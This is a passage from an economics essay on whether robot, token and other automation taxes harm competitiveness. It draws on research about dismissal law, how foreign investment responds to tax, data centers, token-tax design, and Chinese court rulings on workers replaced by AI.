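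A robot tax's effect on technological leadership may matter more. Chinese makers sold 195,000 robots at home in 2025, 55% of the market, and a large home market lets them spread the cost of research and learn from many customers. But foreign makers sold the other 159,000, more than factories in the United States, Japan, South Korea and Germany installed combined. A robot tax in Europe would shrink the home market of European robot makers, but China is now a much larger market for many of them.

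## Employment protection, productivity and innovation

No country has yet put a direct tax on robots, but nearly every rich country has laws on dismissal, and courts and parliaments have changed them many times. Economists therefore have much more evidence on employment protection than on automation taxes. Opponents of either policy argue that a country will fall behind others if it makes replacing workers expensive.

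The evidence on dismissal law supports a narrower version of that case. Strict protection probably lowers productivity somewhat in industries that lay off many people, and it steers firms away from risky new technology. But it seems to encourage some kinds of innovation and may lead firms to buy more machines.

### How dismissal costs change what firms do

Severance pay need not affect a firm's decisions. Edward Lazear pointed out in 1990 that workers who value the promise of severance pay may accept a lower wage in return, so employing them costs the firm no more than before. Employment protection distorts firms' decisions when wages cannot fall or when it imposes costs that bring workers no benefit, such as legal fees and months of delay.

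Suppose a worker would produce 8 more units of value over the next few years at another firm, but employment protection law means that ending her current job would use up 10 units in legal fees and lost time. She stays, whereas without the law she would have moved and the country would have gained the 8 units. Firms that expect such costs also hire more cautiously, so growing firms take on fewer people.

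Other effects of employment protection raise productivity. Firms choose new employees more carefully, and workers who expect to stay have a reason to learn methods that are useful only at their own firm. Because protection makes workers more expensive to employ, firms may also buy more equipment, which raises output per worker. But secure workers may put in less effort. Andrea Ichino and Regina Riphahn found that Italian office workers were absent more often after their probation ended.

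So theory predicts that protection reduces both hiring and firing, but not whether productivity rises or falls.

### American court rulings

American employers could traditionally dismiss workers at any time without giving a reason. Between 1972 and 1992, most state courts adopted exceptions to this rule. When a state did so depended largely on which cases happened to reach its highest court, so employers could not easily prepare. *Does Employment Protection Reduce Productivity?* (Autor, Kerr and Kugler, 2007) used difference-in-differences to compare states that adopted an exception with states that had not.

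Only the "good faith" exception, which 13 states adopted, had clear effects. It bars employers from dismissing workers for bad reasons, such as to avoid paying a promised commission. After a state adopted it, manufacturing employment fluctuated 5% to 12% less from year to year, and about 7% fewer new plants opened.

Autor and colleagues also followed about 5,700 plants that operated throughout the period and accounted for over a quarter of American manufacturing. In states with the good faith exception, these plants invested about 7% more, and their output per worker rose by 1% to 4%. But their total factor productivity fell by 1.4% to 2.3%, meaning they got less output from their workers and equipment combined. Whether these states became more competitive therefore depends on which measure of productivity is used.

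There are good reasons to doubt that the rulings caused all of these changes. Manufacturing employment grew by about 8% more in the adopting states, which is too much to attribute to a law that makes hiring riskier, and the growth at the large plants began a year before the rulings. California and Arizona, the two largest states to adopt the exception, were booming in the late 1980s for other reasons. Investment had slumped before the rulings, so part of the later rise may have been a recovery. Autor and colleagues call their findings "suggestive but inconclusive."

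The effects on hiring and firing peaked about three years after a ruling and then faded. Employers had probably overestimated the cost, because personnel and legal journals exaggerated the reach of the rulings and the penalties. Korean firms may have similarly overreacted when their government cut the tax credit for automation.

### Productivity across industries

*Job protection legislation and productivity growth in OECD countries* (Bassanini, Nunziata and Venn, 2009) compares industries within countries. Dismissal law constrains industries that rely on layoffs much more than those that shrink by not replacing people who leave. The paper uses each industry's layoff rate in the United States, where the law is lightest, to estimate how often that industry would lay off workers without legal obstacles. It measures the strictness of national law with an OECD index that runs from 0 to 6.

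In their data on 19 industries in 11 countries from 1982 to 2003, total factor productivity grew more slowly in high-layoff industries where the law was strict. The law widened the gap in annual growth between two industries, in percentage points, by about

0.20 × (difference in layoff rates) × (strictness of the law).

Suppose firms lay off 6% of workers a year in one industry and 4% in another. In a country that scores 2 on the index, productivity in the first industry would lose 0.8 points a year relative to the second, compared with a country with no dismissal law.

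This formula estimates a gap between industries, so calculating a national loss requires an assumption about which industries the law affects. Bassanini and colleagues tried several such assumptions for a one-point cut in the index, the difference between the United Kingdom and the United States. If the law affects only the six industries with persistently high layoffs, the cut would raise average productivity growth by about 0.15 points a year. If it affects every industry with a layoff rate above 3%, the average industry would gain 0.35 to 0.40 points.

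Employment protection was about two points stricter in the average OECD country than in the United States. On the lower estimate, this reduced the average country's growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year, which adds up to 6% over twenty years. Even that may be too high, because job security may make workers more productive in industries with few layoffs. Part of the gap between industries would then be a gain in those industries rather than a loss in the others.

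The study also leaves open whether employment protection slows growth permanently or causes a single drop in productivity spread over many years. Its results come from lasting differences between countries, and changes in the law had no detectable effect of their own. Most reforms in this period relaxed the rules on temporary contracts, and Bassanini and colleagues found no effect of these rules on productivity.

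Comparisons of whole countries sometimes give the opposite result. Stephen Nickell and Richard Layard found slightly faster productivity growth where protection was stricter. But countries differ in so many other ways that such comparisons are weak evidence, which is why Bassanini and colleagues compared industries.

Employment protection also has benefits that productivity figures leave out. TUAC, the trade unions' advisory committee to the OECD, argues in *Employment Protection Legislation* (2026) that protection stabilizes employment and limits sharp rises in unemployment during recessions. The steadier employment in the American plants is consistent with this, and most studies find that protection has only small effects on the total number of jobs.

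### More patents, but a smaller share of radical ones

A firm can promise an engineer part of the rewards for spending years on a risky idea, then dismiss her once the idea works. An engineer who expects this will choose safer work. Acharya, Baghai and Subramanian (2013), in *Labor Laws and Innovation*, argue that laws restricting dismissal make the firm's promise more believable and so encourage risky projects. Changes to dismissal laws in five countries between 1970 and 2002 supported this argument, while other kinds of labor law had no such benefit. A National Bureau of Economic Research summary, also titled *Labor Laws and Innovation*, reports that the effect was strongest in industries that depend heavily on innovation.

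Acharya, Baghai and Subramanian (2014), in *Wrongful Discharge Laws and Innovation*, then studied the American rulings that Autor and colleagues had examined. They found that the rulings, especially the good faith exception, led to more innovation and more new firms. This can be consistent with the 7% fall in new plants, because Autor and colleagues counted manufacturing plants, many of which belong to existing companies, while new firms also include software companies. But California adopted the exception in 1980, just as its computer industry began to grow rapidly, so the ruling could appear to increase innovation for the same reason that it seemed to create jobs.

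Griffith and Macartney (2014), in *Employment Protection Legislation, Multinational Firms, and Innovation*, distinguish between incremental innovation, which improves existing technology, and radical innovation, which makes workers' skills obsolete. In their model, a firm's effort is

- incremental: (1 − β)δ(γ − 1/γ) × Z
- radical: [(1 − β)δ(γ² − 1/γ²) − φk/γ²] × Z

An incremental innovation multiplies productivity by γ and a radical one by γ². The firm earns δ per unit of productivity and keeps a share 1 − β of these earnings, and workers get the rest. Z is the extra productivity from workers' efforts to make the new technology work. It rises with employment protection because secure workers expect to stay and share the gains. A radical innovation also forces the firm to replace its workers at a cost of φ each, and k reflects the number of workers.

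Employment protection raises both Z and φ, so it always encourages incremental innovation but could encourage or discourage radical innovation. With parameter values that Griffith and Macartney consider realistic, it discourages a radical innovation unless it would more than triple productivity.

One study examined patent applications by 1,378 subsidiaries of 343 multinationals in 12 European countries. It compared subsidiaries of the same company to control for differences between companies, and counted a patent as more radical if more of its citations were to scientific journals. The same companies patented more in countries with strict employment protection, but their patents from countries with light protection were, on average, more radical by this measure.

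If Germany or Italy, which both scored 2.8 on the OECD index, had moved to the average of 2.3, multinationals' patenting there would have fallen by about 20% and radical innovation would have risen by about 5%. However, the estimate for radical innovation holds the total number of citations fixed, so the 5% is a rise in the scientific share of citations. With 20% fewer patents and a 5% larger share, Germany would have had roughly 16% less advanced innovation in total. On this reading, the result does not support weaker protection, even for a government that cares only about advanced technology.

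Griffith and Macartney warn that they compare countries at one point in time, and that strict dismissal law tends to go with other institutions, such as coordinated wage bargaining. They also studied only subsidiaries that had applied for patents, so a company that avoided Germany altogether does not appear in the German figures.

### Saint-Paul's theory of specialization

The economist Gilles Saint-Paul offers a different explanation for the same pattern. Demand for a new product is hard to predict and many new products fail, so firms that launch them often have to dismiss workers. Demand for a mature product is steadier, so firms in a country with high dismissal costs prefer to make and improve mature products, while firms in a more flexible country launch new ones. As a product matures, its production moves from the flexible country to the strict one.

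Peter Hall and David Soskice similarly contrast Germany, which specializes in improving existing technology, with the United Kingdom and the United States, which specialize in radically new technology. Griffith and Macartney acknowledge that their data cannot separate these explanations from their own.

In Saint-Paul's theory, strict employment protection changes what a country exports but does not necessarily reduce the total. A country with strict protection could have a large trade surplus in cars and machine tools while other countries launch the new industries. The country with strict protection would probably miss the high profits that the first seller of a successful product can earn, so its people may be somewhat poorer even if its exports are strong.

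Murphy, Siedschlag and McQuinn (2012), in *Employment Protection and Innovation Intensity*, found support for the theory in data on OECD countries from 1990 to 1999. Stricter protection was associated with significantly less innovation in industries where jobs are often created and cut. Limits on temporary contracts mattered more than other rules, although Bassanini and colleagues found that such limits had no effect on productivity.

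Researchers still disagree on the overall effect. *Employment protection and investment opportunities* (2026) examines it using Tobin's q, the ratio of a firm's market value to the cost of replacing its assets, a common measure of how investors rate its prospects. It describes the expected effect as unclear, since protection may encourage innovation but also makes firms less flexible.

### Does dismissal law explain Europe's technology gap?

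From the mid-1990s, productivity grew more slowly in the European Union than in the United States, after decades in which Europe had been catching up. *Employment protection, technology choice, and worker allocation* (Bartelsman, Gautier and de Wind, 2016) links this reversal to dismissal costs. Firms were reorganizing their work around computers and the internet. Many of these projects failed, and firms profited by expanding the few that succeeded.

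In simplified form, a project is worth trying if

p × G > (1 − p) × C,

where p is the chance of success, G is the gain from success and C is the cost of closing the project if it fails. Bartelsman and colleagues put the cost of dismissing a worker at one month of output in the United States and seven in Europe. A project with a 20% chance of success is then worth trying in the United States if success would bring in more than 4 months of output per worker, but in Europe it would have to bring in 28. For a project with a 90% chance, the thresholds are about 0.1 and 0.8 months, so the law hardly matters.

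Industries were ranked by risk using the share of workers with broadband access, because productivity differed more between firms in industries where broadband was more common. About half of European workers were in the riskier industries, compared with nearly 60% of American workers. Between 1990 and 2005, the riskier industries in the United States went from 60% more productive than the rest to twice as productive. In the EU, their lead stayed at around 40%.

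Dismissal laws changed little over this period, so they alone cannot explain why the gap opened when it did. Bartelsman and colleagues argue that the new technology made the same laws more expensive. In 2011 they called this a "prominent cause" of the divergence, but in the published version they claim only that their model is consistent with it. If AI projects are as unpredictable as those of the 1990s, the cost of strict protection may be rising again.

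Yann Coatanlem and Oliver Coste use a similar argument to explain why Europe has so few large technology companies. They estimated in 2024 that restructuring costs a large company about 7 months' pay per dismissed worker in the United States, 31 in Germany and 38 in France. These figures are higher than those of Bartelsman and colleagues, probably because they include more of the costs of restructuring. A company that expects most of its projects to fail would do better to run them in the United States, while European companies keep investing in cars and machinery. Coatanlem and Coste propose relaxing protection only for highly paid employees, who do most of the work on such projects.

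Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness for the European Commission also counts restructuring costs among the handicaps of European firms, but it gives more weight to other problems. The EU raises only about 5% of the world's venture capital, compared with 52% in the United States. Differences in national rules also make it harder for a new company to sell across the EU than for an American one to sell in all fifty states.

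The United Kingdom had the second-lightest dismissal law in the OECD in the years that Bassanini and colleagues studied. If restructuring costs were the main obstacle to building large technology companies, Britain should have produced some on the scale of Google or Microsoft, and it has not. In 2014 Google bought DeepMind, an AI company founded in London. Britain's experience fits better with explanations based on capital and market size.

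However, Bartelsman and colleagues found that EU countries with light employment protection did better in the late 1990s than those with strict protection. An EU-wide shortage of capital or customers would not explain that gap, but differences between national capital markets might.

These causes also reinforce one another. In the formula above, dismissal law raises C, while a fragmented market and scarce capital reduce G. European projects face both problems, so relaxing dismissal law would do more good if Europe also had a larger market, and vice versa. Nobody has convincingly measured how much of the gap each cause explains.

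### Strict laws, works councils and robots

Dismissal costs can encourage or discourage automation. A growing firm can avoid future dismissal costs by buying a robot instead of hiring. But a firm that is not growing saves nothing by automating if it has to keep paying the workers whose jobs the robot does.

Evidence on whether stronger labor protection leads firms to automate is mixed. Autor and colleagues found that American plants bought more equipment after the good faith rulings. Silvio Traverso, Massimiliano Vatiero and Enrico Zaninotto (2023) studied 19 Western countries between 2006 and 2016 and found that firms adopted fewer robots where dismissal law was stricter. Giorgio Presidente (2023) found that countries with stronger labor institutions used more robots, particularly in industries that require large investments in equipment that is hard to resell. Once firms have made these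 investments, workers can demand higher pay, which gives firms a reason to automate.

Many European workplaces also have works councils, elected bodies of employees that management must inform and consult. Filippo Belloc, Gabriel Burdin and Fabio Landini studied more than 20,000 workplaces in 28 European countries and found that those with some form of employee representation were more likely to use robots, even after allowing for other differences. One possible reason is that workers who can negotiate over retraining and new tasks have less to fear from robots.

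This correlation may partly reflect workplace size, since employee representation is most common in large workplaces, which also automate first. Evidence from Germany is less uniform. Sabrina Genz, Lutz Bellmann and Britta Matthes (2019) found that workplaces with a works council used less digital technology on average than those without one, but more where the work was physically demanding.

Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining (2021) had a better experiment, although it concerns company boards, not works councils. A 1994 German reform abolished the requirement for new stock corporations to give workers a third of the seats on the supervisory board, but firms founded just before the cutoff had to keep the worker seats. The firms with worker representatives ended up with more capital and paid about the same wages. So giving workers a say in decisions does not appear to drive investment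 away.

Even where employment protection does not stop automation, it can change which workers automation harms. Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues (2021) found that German workers in industries that added robots mostly stayed with their employers and often took on new tasks, while manufacturers hired fewer young people.

### From dismissal law to automation taxes

None of these studies measures exports, so they offer no direct evidence that strict protection reduces them. The only direct evidence on where companies invest is that multinationals patent more in countries with strict protection, although a smaller share of those patents is for advanced technology. The evidence that strict protection slows productivity growth is stronger. Each point on the OECD index lowers growth by perhaps 0.15 to 0.4 percentage points a year, and the lower figure is safer. The clearest pattern is that countries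 with strict laws have smaller high-risk industries, which matters most for a country's ability to lead in advanced technology.

An automation tax is unlikely to have the same effects as a dismissal law. A dismissal law makes workers more expensive to employ, so it can encourage a growing firm to automate, while an automation tax encourages the same firm to hire. Dismissal law also covers job losses unrelated to automation, such as those caused by a recession or a failed product. Finally, a tax raises revenue that the government can spend or return, whereas any money wasted on legal fees and delay under a dismissal law is lost.

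Strict employment protection can also cost a firm much more than a robot tax. If a firm buys a $100,000 robot to replace two workers who each earn $50,000 a year, a 5% robot tax costs it $5,000. Dismissing the workers with seven months' severance pay each costs about $58,000, nearly twelve times as much, although the firm pays no severance if it waits until they retire. We can therefore learn little about a robot tax of a few percent from the damage that economists attribute to strict protection.

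The timing of the cost matters most for risky projects. A firm pays dismissal costs when a project fails, so they raise C in the formula above. It pays a token tax only while it uses AI, so closing a failed project costs no more than before. A robot tax falls in between, because the firm pays when it buys the robot and may not get the tax back when it sells the robot. Of the automation taxes under discussion, a layoff tax is the most like dismissal law. A firm would owe it just after a new product had failed, and the evidence on risky industries gives good reason to expect that it would discourage firms from trying new products.

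## Where investment goes and how the design of the tax matters

A company can escape a national tax by building its next factory or data center in another country. Nobody knows how many companies would do so because of an automation tax, but economists have measured for four decades how foreign investment responds to taxes on profits. Their evidence mainly covers one meaning of competitiveness, the location of investment.

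### How far investment moves

Studies usually measure the effect of tax on foreign investment as the percentage by which investment in a country falls when the country raises its tax rate by one percentage point. *Taxation and Foreign Direct Investment* (2001) combined 25 studies and found an average fall of 3.3%. *FDI and Taxation* (Feld and Heckemeyer, 2009) used about 700 estimates and found a smaller fall of 1.7% using the middle estimate from each study, or 1.4% using the most precise one.

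Publication bias would produce this kind of gap. Journals prefer statistically significant results, and a small study with imprecise estimates can get one only if it finds a large effect. Published small studies therefore tend to overstate effects, and more precise studies deserve more trust.

However precise their estimates, most of these studies use data on foreign direct investment, which measures money crossing borders rather than spending on factories and equipment. If an American company sends $100 million to its subsidiary in Luxembourg, which spends the money on a German factory, the statistics count $100 million of investment in each country. In *International tax spillovers and tangible investment*, Keen, Liu and Pallan (2023) collected figures on what foreign-owned companies spent on buildings and equipment in 32 countries, most of them in the EU. This spending was about half of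 recorded foreign direct investment, and it fell by about 3.6% for each percentage point increase in the tax rate. When they ran the same analysis on foreign direct investment, the effect was much smaller and could have been due to chance.

Their figure is probably on the high side. Their estimates ranged from 1.6% to 10% depending on the method, and Feld and Heckemeyer found that studies of national totals, like this one, tend to produce larger estimates than studies of individual companies. A range of 1.5% to 3.5% per percentage point of tax seems reasonable. In that range, a country that receives $20 billion a year in foreign investment would lose between $0.6 billion and $1.4 billion of it a year if it raised its tax rate by two points.

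Tax rates in other countries affected investment in a country as much as its own rate did. A country can therefore lose investment when other countries cut their taxes, even if it leaves its own unchanged. If it raises its taxes and its rivals raise theirs by the same amount, it avoids most of the loss.

The most useful result for an automation tax comes from Keen and colleagues, who found that investment responded strongly to the headline tax rate on profits but hardly at all to the marginal effective rate. The marginal effective rate is the share of the return that tax takes from an investment only just worth making, and it depends heavily on how quickly firms can deduct the cost of equipment. Cutting a tax break for equipment, as South Korea did, raises only the marginal rate, so it may drive away less foreign investment than a higher corporate tax that brings in the same revenue, though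 I would not rely too heavily on this.

 

Marginal rates changed little over the period, so there was little to measure. The American evidence on early deductions shows that domestic firms respond strongly to the tax treatment of equipment.

Losing some foreign investment need not slow a country's growth. Gechert and Heimberger (2021), in *Do corporate tax cuts boost economic growth?*, combined 441 estimates from 42 studies and found that published results are skewed toward those in which tax cuts increase growth. After correcting for this, they could not rule out that corporate taxes have no effect on growth. Economists still disagree widely about how corporate taxes affect investment and wages. Chodorow-Reich (2025), in *The Neoclassical Theory of Firm Investment and Taxes*, attributes this disagreement to sixty years of misapplied investment theory.

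### Market size, skills and tax planning

Large countries tend to charge higher corporate taxes than small ones and still attract factories. In its sample, *Economic Integration and Agglomeration of Multinational Production with Transfer Pricing* (2022) reports a correlation of 0.75 between the size of an economy and its tax rate. One likely reason is that companies want to be near their customers, so Germany can charge more than Ireland before companies leave.

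Companies also want to be near their suppliers and competitors. Feld and Heckemeyer cite evidence that new firms are less sensitive to tax in such clusters. They also cite work showing that a tax drives away less investment if the government spends the revenue on services that firms need.

Skilled people respond to taxes too, but mostly to taxes on their own pay. Irwin and colleagues concede that high taxes can drive innovative firms away, citing a study by Ufuk Akcigit and others on where inventors choose to live. A robot tax or token tax does not directly lower an inventor's take-home pay, so that study is weak evidence against either tax.

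Tax planning also keeps some factories where they are. In a study of foreign-owned firms in Germany between 1996 and 2005, Michael Overesch found that they invested more the further the German tax rate was above their home country's, presumably because they could report much of the profit elsewhere. This supports Bogenschneider's claim that high-tax countries can attract multinationals, though only while the firms can keep avoiding the tax.

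### Data centers

Data centers should be easier to move than most factories. Their product travels by cable, they employ few people, and a company can train a model anywhere that has enough chips and power. American states compete for them by exempting their equipment from sales tax.

Suppose a data center has $3 billion of equipment that lasts five years and draws 100 megawatts around the clock. A 6% sales tax on the equipment would cost $180 million, or $36 million a year. Paying one cent more per kilowatt-hour for electricity would add about $9 million a year. But if the equipment stood idle for a year while the owner waited for a grid connection, it would lose a fifth of its life, worth $600 million. A sales tax exemption is therefore worth more to the owner than power that is one cent cheaper, but much less than getting power a year sooner.

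Faivre and Cen report that Virginia lawmakers approved what is apparently the first American tax tied directly to the electricity that data centers use, while Ohio and Utah moved to limit incentives or attach conditions. In Ohio, a utility told households to expect their bills to rise by $27 in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centers. Large data centers there must now pay for at least 85% of the power capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. Once a company has signed such a contract, leaving to avoid a new tax would be expensive.

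A national tax would probably drive away fewer data centers than a state tax at the same rate. A company can avoid a Virginia tax by building in a neighboring state under the same federal law and currency, but if it leaves the United States, it has to deal with a different legal system and, for the most advanced chips, American export controls.

### One revenue target under four taxes

Suppose a government wants to raise $1 billion a year and can choose among four taxes. If nobody changes what they do, it needs these rates:

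| Tax | What it applies to | Rate needed | What it puts at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot tax | $10 billion of robots and similar equipment | 10% | Manufacturers' exports |
| Tax on computing centers | $20 billion of chips and servers | 5% | The next data center |
| Token tax | $10 billion of AI services used in the country | 10% | Exports by firms that use AI |
| Tax on profits | $100 billion of company profits | 1 percentage point | Foreign firms' investment and reported profits |

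The robot tax raises costs in the industries that face the most foreign competition. If robots make up 2% of a manufacturer's costs, the tax would raise its total costs by 0.2%. With a trade elasticity of 5, its exports would then fall by about 1%, before counting any rise in wages. A company with plants in several countries could also put its new robots in a country that does not tax them.

A tax on computing centers applies where the machines are, so it raises the cost of AI services that the country exports but not of those it imports. If a fifth of the new data centers went abroad, the tax would raise only $800 million. The government would then have to raise the rate to 6.25% to reach its target, which would drive more data centers away. This is also the only one of the four taxes that falls directly on training new models, so it poses the greatest threat to a country's lead in AI.

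Under a token tax, companies gain nothing by moving a data center, because their customers pay the tax wherever the model runs. But the tax makes those customers less competitive. An exporter that spends 5% of its costs on AI would see its production costs rise by 0.5% and its exports fall by about 2.5%.

The tax on profits adds nothing to the price of a robot or an AI service, and a firm that only breaks even pays none of it. But it might reduce foreign companies' investment in the country by 1.5% to 3.5%. Multinationals would also report less profit there. According to World Commerce Review's *Balancing profit shifting and investment*, studies of individual firms find that reported profits fall by a little over 1% for each percentage point of tax, and studies of whole countries find a much larger drop. If multinationals earned half of the $100 billion in profits and the existing rate were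 25%, the extra point would raise about $870 million instead of $1 billion. The tax would also do nothing to slow automation.

American politicians have proposed several such taxes. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) describes plans ranging from token taxes to an excise on the energy data centers use, with Senator Elizabeth Warren among the leading supporters. Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill for a one-time tax on large AI companies, paid in stock, to start a public investment fund.

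A one-time tax on what companies already own is hard to avoid if nobody expects it. Korinek and Lockwood find it attractive in theory for that reason, but note that it resembles expropriation and that a government cannot easily promise never to repeat it. Investors who expect a second tax would put their next AI company elsewhere.

### Taxing AI where people use it

A country charges a destination-based tax where a product is used, so the tax applies to imports but not exports. Value-added tax (VAT), the sales tax used in Europe and most other countries, works this way. Suppose France put a 10% destination-based tax on AI services. A French company selling a €100 subscription to a French customer would charge €110, and so would an American company. If the French company sold the same subscription in Brazil, it would owe no French tax and could charge €100. The tax would not put it at a disadvantage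 to its American competitor in either market, so it would give the company no reason to move.

A French car maker that uses AI would still be worse off, because it would pay €110 for what its German competitor buys for €100 while competing with German cars at home and abroad. VAT avoids this problem by letting firms reclaim the tax on whatever they buy to make their products, but a plain token tax has no such refund.

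The exemption for business use that Korinek and Lockwood propose would spare the car maker this cost, and Irwin and colleagues adopt it too.

The exemption costs a lot of revenue. If households buy only $2 billion of the $10 billion of AI services in the example, raising $1 billion requires a 50% rate. Korinek and Lockwood note that the harm from a tax tends to grow with the square of its rate. By that rule, a 50% tax on $2 billion does about five times as much harm as a 10% tax on $10 billion, if households and firms are equally sensitive to price.

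The exemption also removes the tax's effect on jobs. A firm that replaced its clerks with AI would pay no token tax, so the tax could no longer discourage firms from doing so. Irwin and colleagues present the token tax as a kind of robot tax, but with this exemption it would only raise money.

A government that wanted to slow automation without hurting exporters could tax businesses' use of AI tokens and refund part of the tax to exporters. A company that sold 40% of its output abroad would reclaim 40% of the token tax it paid. This would protect its foreign sales but not its sales at home, where it would still compete with imports made using untaxed AI. Taxing the AI used to make those imports would require knowing how much AI foreign factories had used.

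Korinek and Lockwood would go further and rely more on general consumption taxes as AI reduces the share of income that comes from work. A consumption tax with a constant rate takes the same share of people's spending now and in twenty years, so it doesn't discourage saving. Companies can't avoid it by moving machines abroad, because the tax depends on where people shop. Korinek and Lockwood estimate that replacing all American taxes with a consumption tax would require a rate of about 37.5%.

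### Charging by the token or by the price

A token is a poor measure of what AI is worth. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, summarizes David Friedman's objections to a token tax proposed by the investor Mark Cuban. A million tokens might be spam or valuable legal analysis. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, and the same content takes two to three times as many tokens in Mandarin as in English, and 10 to 15 times as many in some rarer languages. A flat charge per token would therefore tax the same content more heavily in some languages than in others.

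A flat charge also becomes larger relative to the price as AI gets cheaper. A tax of $1 per million tokens adds 10% to the price of a model that costs $10 per million and 200% to the price of one that costs 50 cents, so the tax would fall most heavily on cheap models.

Irwin and colleagues would charge a percentage of the bill instead, with separate rates for different families of models, and only on AI companies above a certain size. They still worry that companies will under-report their tokens, especially the hidden ones a model produces while reasoning. They propose that cloud companies, which run many of the models, check the counts against their own records. If that failed, the tax office would charge a standard amount based on average use, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the model itself. They admit that only the inspections would work today. A percentage tax could probably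 rely on invoices in most cases, as sales taxes do.

They prefer taxing tokens to taxing computation because a company that halved the computation behind an answer would halve its computation tax, even though the answer replaced just as much human work. That is a good reason if the aim is to protect jobs, but if the aim is to raise revenue with little harm, rewarding companies for using fewer chips is hardly a drawback.

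### Ways around a token tax

The largest gap in a token tax is that firms can run models themselves. Developers of open-weight models publish the files needed to run them, so anyone with suitable computers can use them without buying tokens. Suppose a firm pays $100 for an AI service and could do the same work on its own machines for $105. A 10% token tax raises the price of the service to $110, so the firm switches. The government collects nothing, and the country spends $5 more on the same work.

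American firms are already adopting Chinese open-weight models without a tax. In October 2025, Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said that Airbnb relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen because it was good, fast and cheap. A token tax on American AI services would strengthen this trend. At least for a government that cares about its lead in technology, that is a more serious objection to the tax than the loss of data centers.

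The tax could still reach firms that rent computers from a cloud company to run an open model, if the cloud company had to report that use. For firms with their own machines, Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips, along with hardware that can record how a chip is used. Neither exists on the scale the tax would need. A tax on the chips would reach these firms, but it would have the same problems as a tax on computing centers.

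Foreign providers are easier to tax when they sell to households, since the EU already makes foreign companies charge VAT on digital services. Multinationals are harder to tax because a company's Irish subsidiary can buy the AI service, write the software with it and send the finished program to the parent company in France without anyone in France using a token.

Firms can also hide AI inside other products. A supplier of accounting software might charge $1,000 a year for a package in which AI does most of the work, but price the AI part at $10. Faivre and Cen raise a similar difficulty with electricity. Search engine results also generate data that companies use to train AI, so it is unclear whether the electricity used to produce them counts as AI use. Firms could likewise avoid a robot tax by calling new machines ordinary equipment. A definition broad enough to prevent this relabeling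 would turn the tax into one on all software or machinery.

### When one country moves first

Digital services taxes are the closest precedent for a token tax. Several European countries adopted them because companies such as Google and Facebook earned large sums from local users and reported the profits elsewhere. The taxes apply to revenue from users in the country, so a company cannot avoid them by moving its offices.

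The United States treated digital services taxes as an attack on American companies. France introduced a 3% tax in 2019, and Washington prepared 25% tariffs on $1.3 billion of French goods, including cosmetics and handbags. It suspended the tariffs before they took effect, and France kept its tax. In June 2025, President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax, three days before companies had to make their first payments. Two days later, Canada announced that it would withdraw the tax.

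A token tax in Europe or Canada would also fall largely on American companies, so it would invite the same response. Taxing AI where people use it prevents a commercial loss but not political retaliation, and the tariffs would hit exporters that have nothing to do with AI. The United States could adopt a token tax without this risk, because most of the companies paying it would be American.

The global minimum tax is an attempt by countries to avoid the problem by acting together. In October 2021, nearly 140 countries agreed that multinationals with sales above €750 million should pay at least 15% tax on their profits in every country. If a company pays only 9% in one country, another country can collect the remaining 6%, so the company gains much less by moving there.

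Keen and colleagues used their estimates to predict how a minimum tax would affect investment. With a 15% minimum, only four of their 32 countries would lose investment: Ireland, Bulgaria, Cyprus, and Bosnia and Herzegovina. With a 20% minimum, Ireland would lose 16% and Spain would gain nearly 7%. Total investment in the 32 countries would rise by up to 3%, because those with the lowest taxes are mostly small, and the larger ones gain more than they lose. Other researchers expect a small fall in investment worldwide. Keen and colleagues also assume that countries above the minimum keep their rates unchanged, and they leave out an important exception in the rules.

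Under that exception, companies can exclude from the minimum tax profits equal to a fixed share of their payroll and equipment. Suppose the share is 5%, and a data center with $3 billion of equipment earns $200 million in a country that does not tax profits. The company can exclude $150 million and owes 15% on the remaining $50 million, which is $7.5 million. Without the exception, it would owe $30 million. The minimum tax therefore does much more to stop companies from moving profits on paper than to stop governments from competing for data centers.

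The agreement also lost much of its reach when the United States objected. Congress considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that applied the rules to American companies. In June 2025, the other G7 countries then agreed to exempt multinationals with American parent companies from the rules that let one country collect the missing tax on profits earned in another.

Irwin and colleagues suggest that a group of willing countries could introduce a token tax together, and point out that the EU passed its privacy and AI laws despite American opposition. A token tax would need fewer participating countries than a tax on profits, because a company can report its profits in whichever country stays out but can only sell to European customers in Europe.

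## Labor protection against AI in practice: China, South Korea, the United States and Europe

China, South Korea, the United States and the countries of the European Union all restrain automation to some degree, although the argument from rivalry assumes that other countries do not. None has a special tax on robots or AI tokens. Their rules and contracts mostly make it more expensive to dismiss people whose work a machine takes over, or require employers to discuss new technology before introducing it. Some of these governments also subsidize firms' purchases of the machines.

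### Court rulings and job targets in China

In November 2022, a technology company in Hangzhou hired a man surnamed Zhou, at 25,000 yuan a month (about $3,640), to check the output of AI models. Language models later took over his work, and the company offered him a lower position at 15,000 yuan. When he refused, it dismissed him and offered 311,695 yuan in compensation. According to the Hangzhou Municipal Government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026), an arbitration panel and two courts found the dismissal unlawful.

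The case depended on a clause in China's Labor Contract Law that lets an employer end a contract after a "major change in the objective circumstances", such as a merger or relocation. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court held that adopting AI was not such a change, and that offering the worker another job at 40% less pay was not reasonable. In a separate statement quoted by Fortune (2026), the court said that companies cannot unilaterally lay people off or cut their pay because of technological progress.

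A Beijing arbitration panel had already reached the same result for a map data collector surnamed Liu, whose employer switched to AI in 2024. According to Caixin's *Chinese Courts Rule Companies Cannot Fire Workers Simply to Replace Them* (2026), Beijing's guidance limits "major change" to events a company could neither foresee nor control. The panel accepted that Liu's employer had adopted AI to stay competitive, but considered this the company's own choice and therefore its own risk.

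These rulings make automation more expensive but don't prohibit it. Zhou's employer offered him about a year's pay in compensation, so if AI did all his work, the company would recover that money in about a year, before counting the cost of the AI. Companies can still retrain workers, negotiate departures or leave jobs unfilled when people quit. Earlier rulings don't bind Chinese courts, though judges use published cases like these as a guide.

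The government wants to limit job losses too. In its employment plan for 2026–2030, it promises to stabilize jobs in textiles, light manufacturing, construction and foreign trade, according to Reuters' *China issues five year employment plan vows to keep job market stable*. Apart from construction, these are industries in which Chinese firms compete hard abroad, so by the argument from rivalry, one would expect China to do the least to protect jobs in them.

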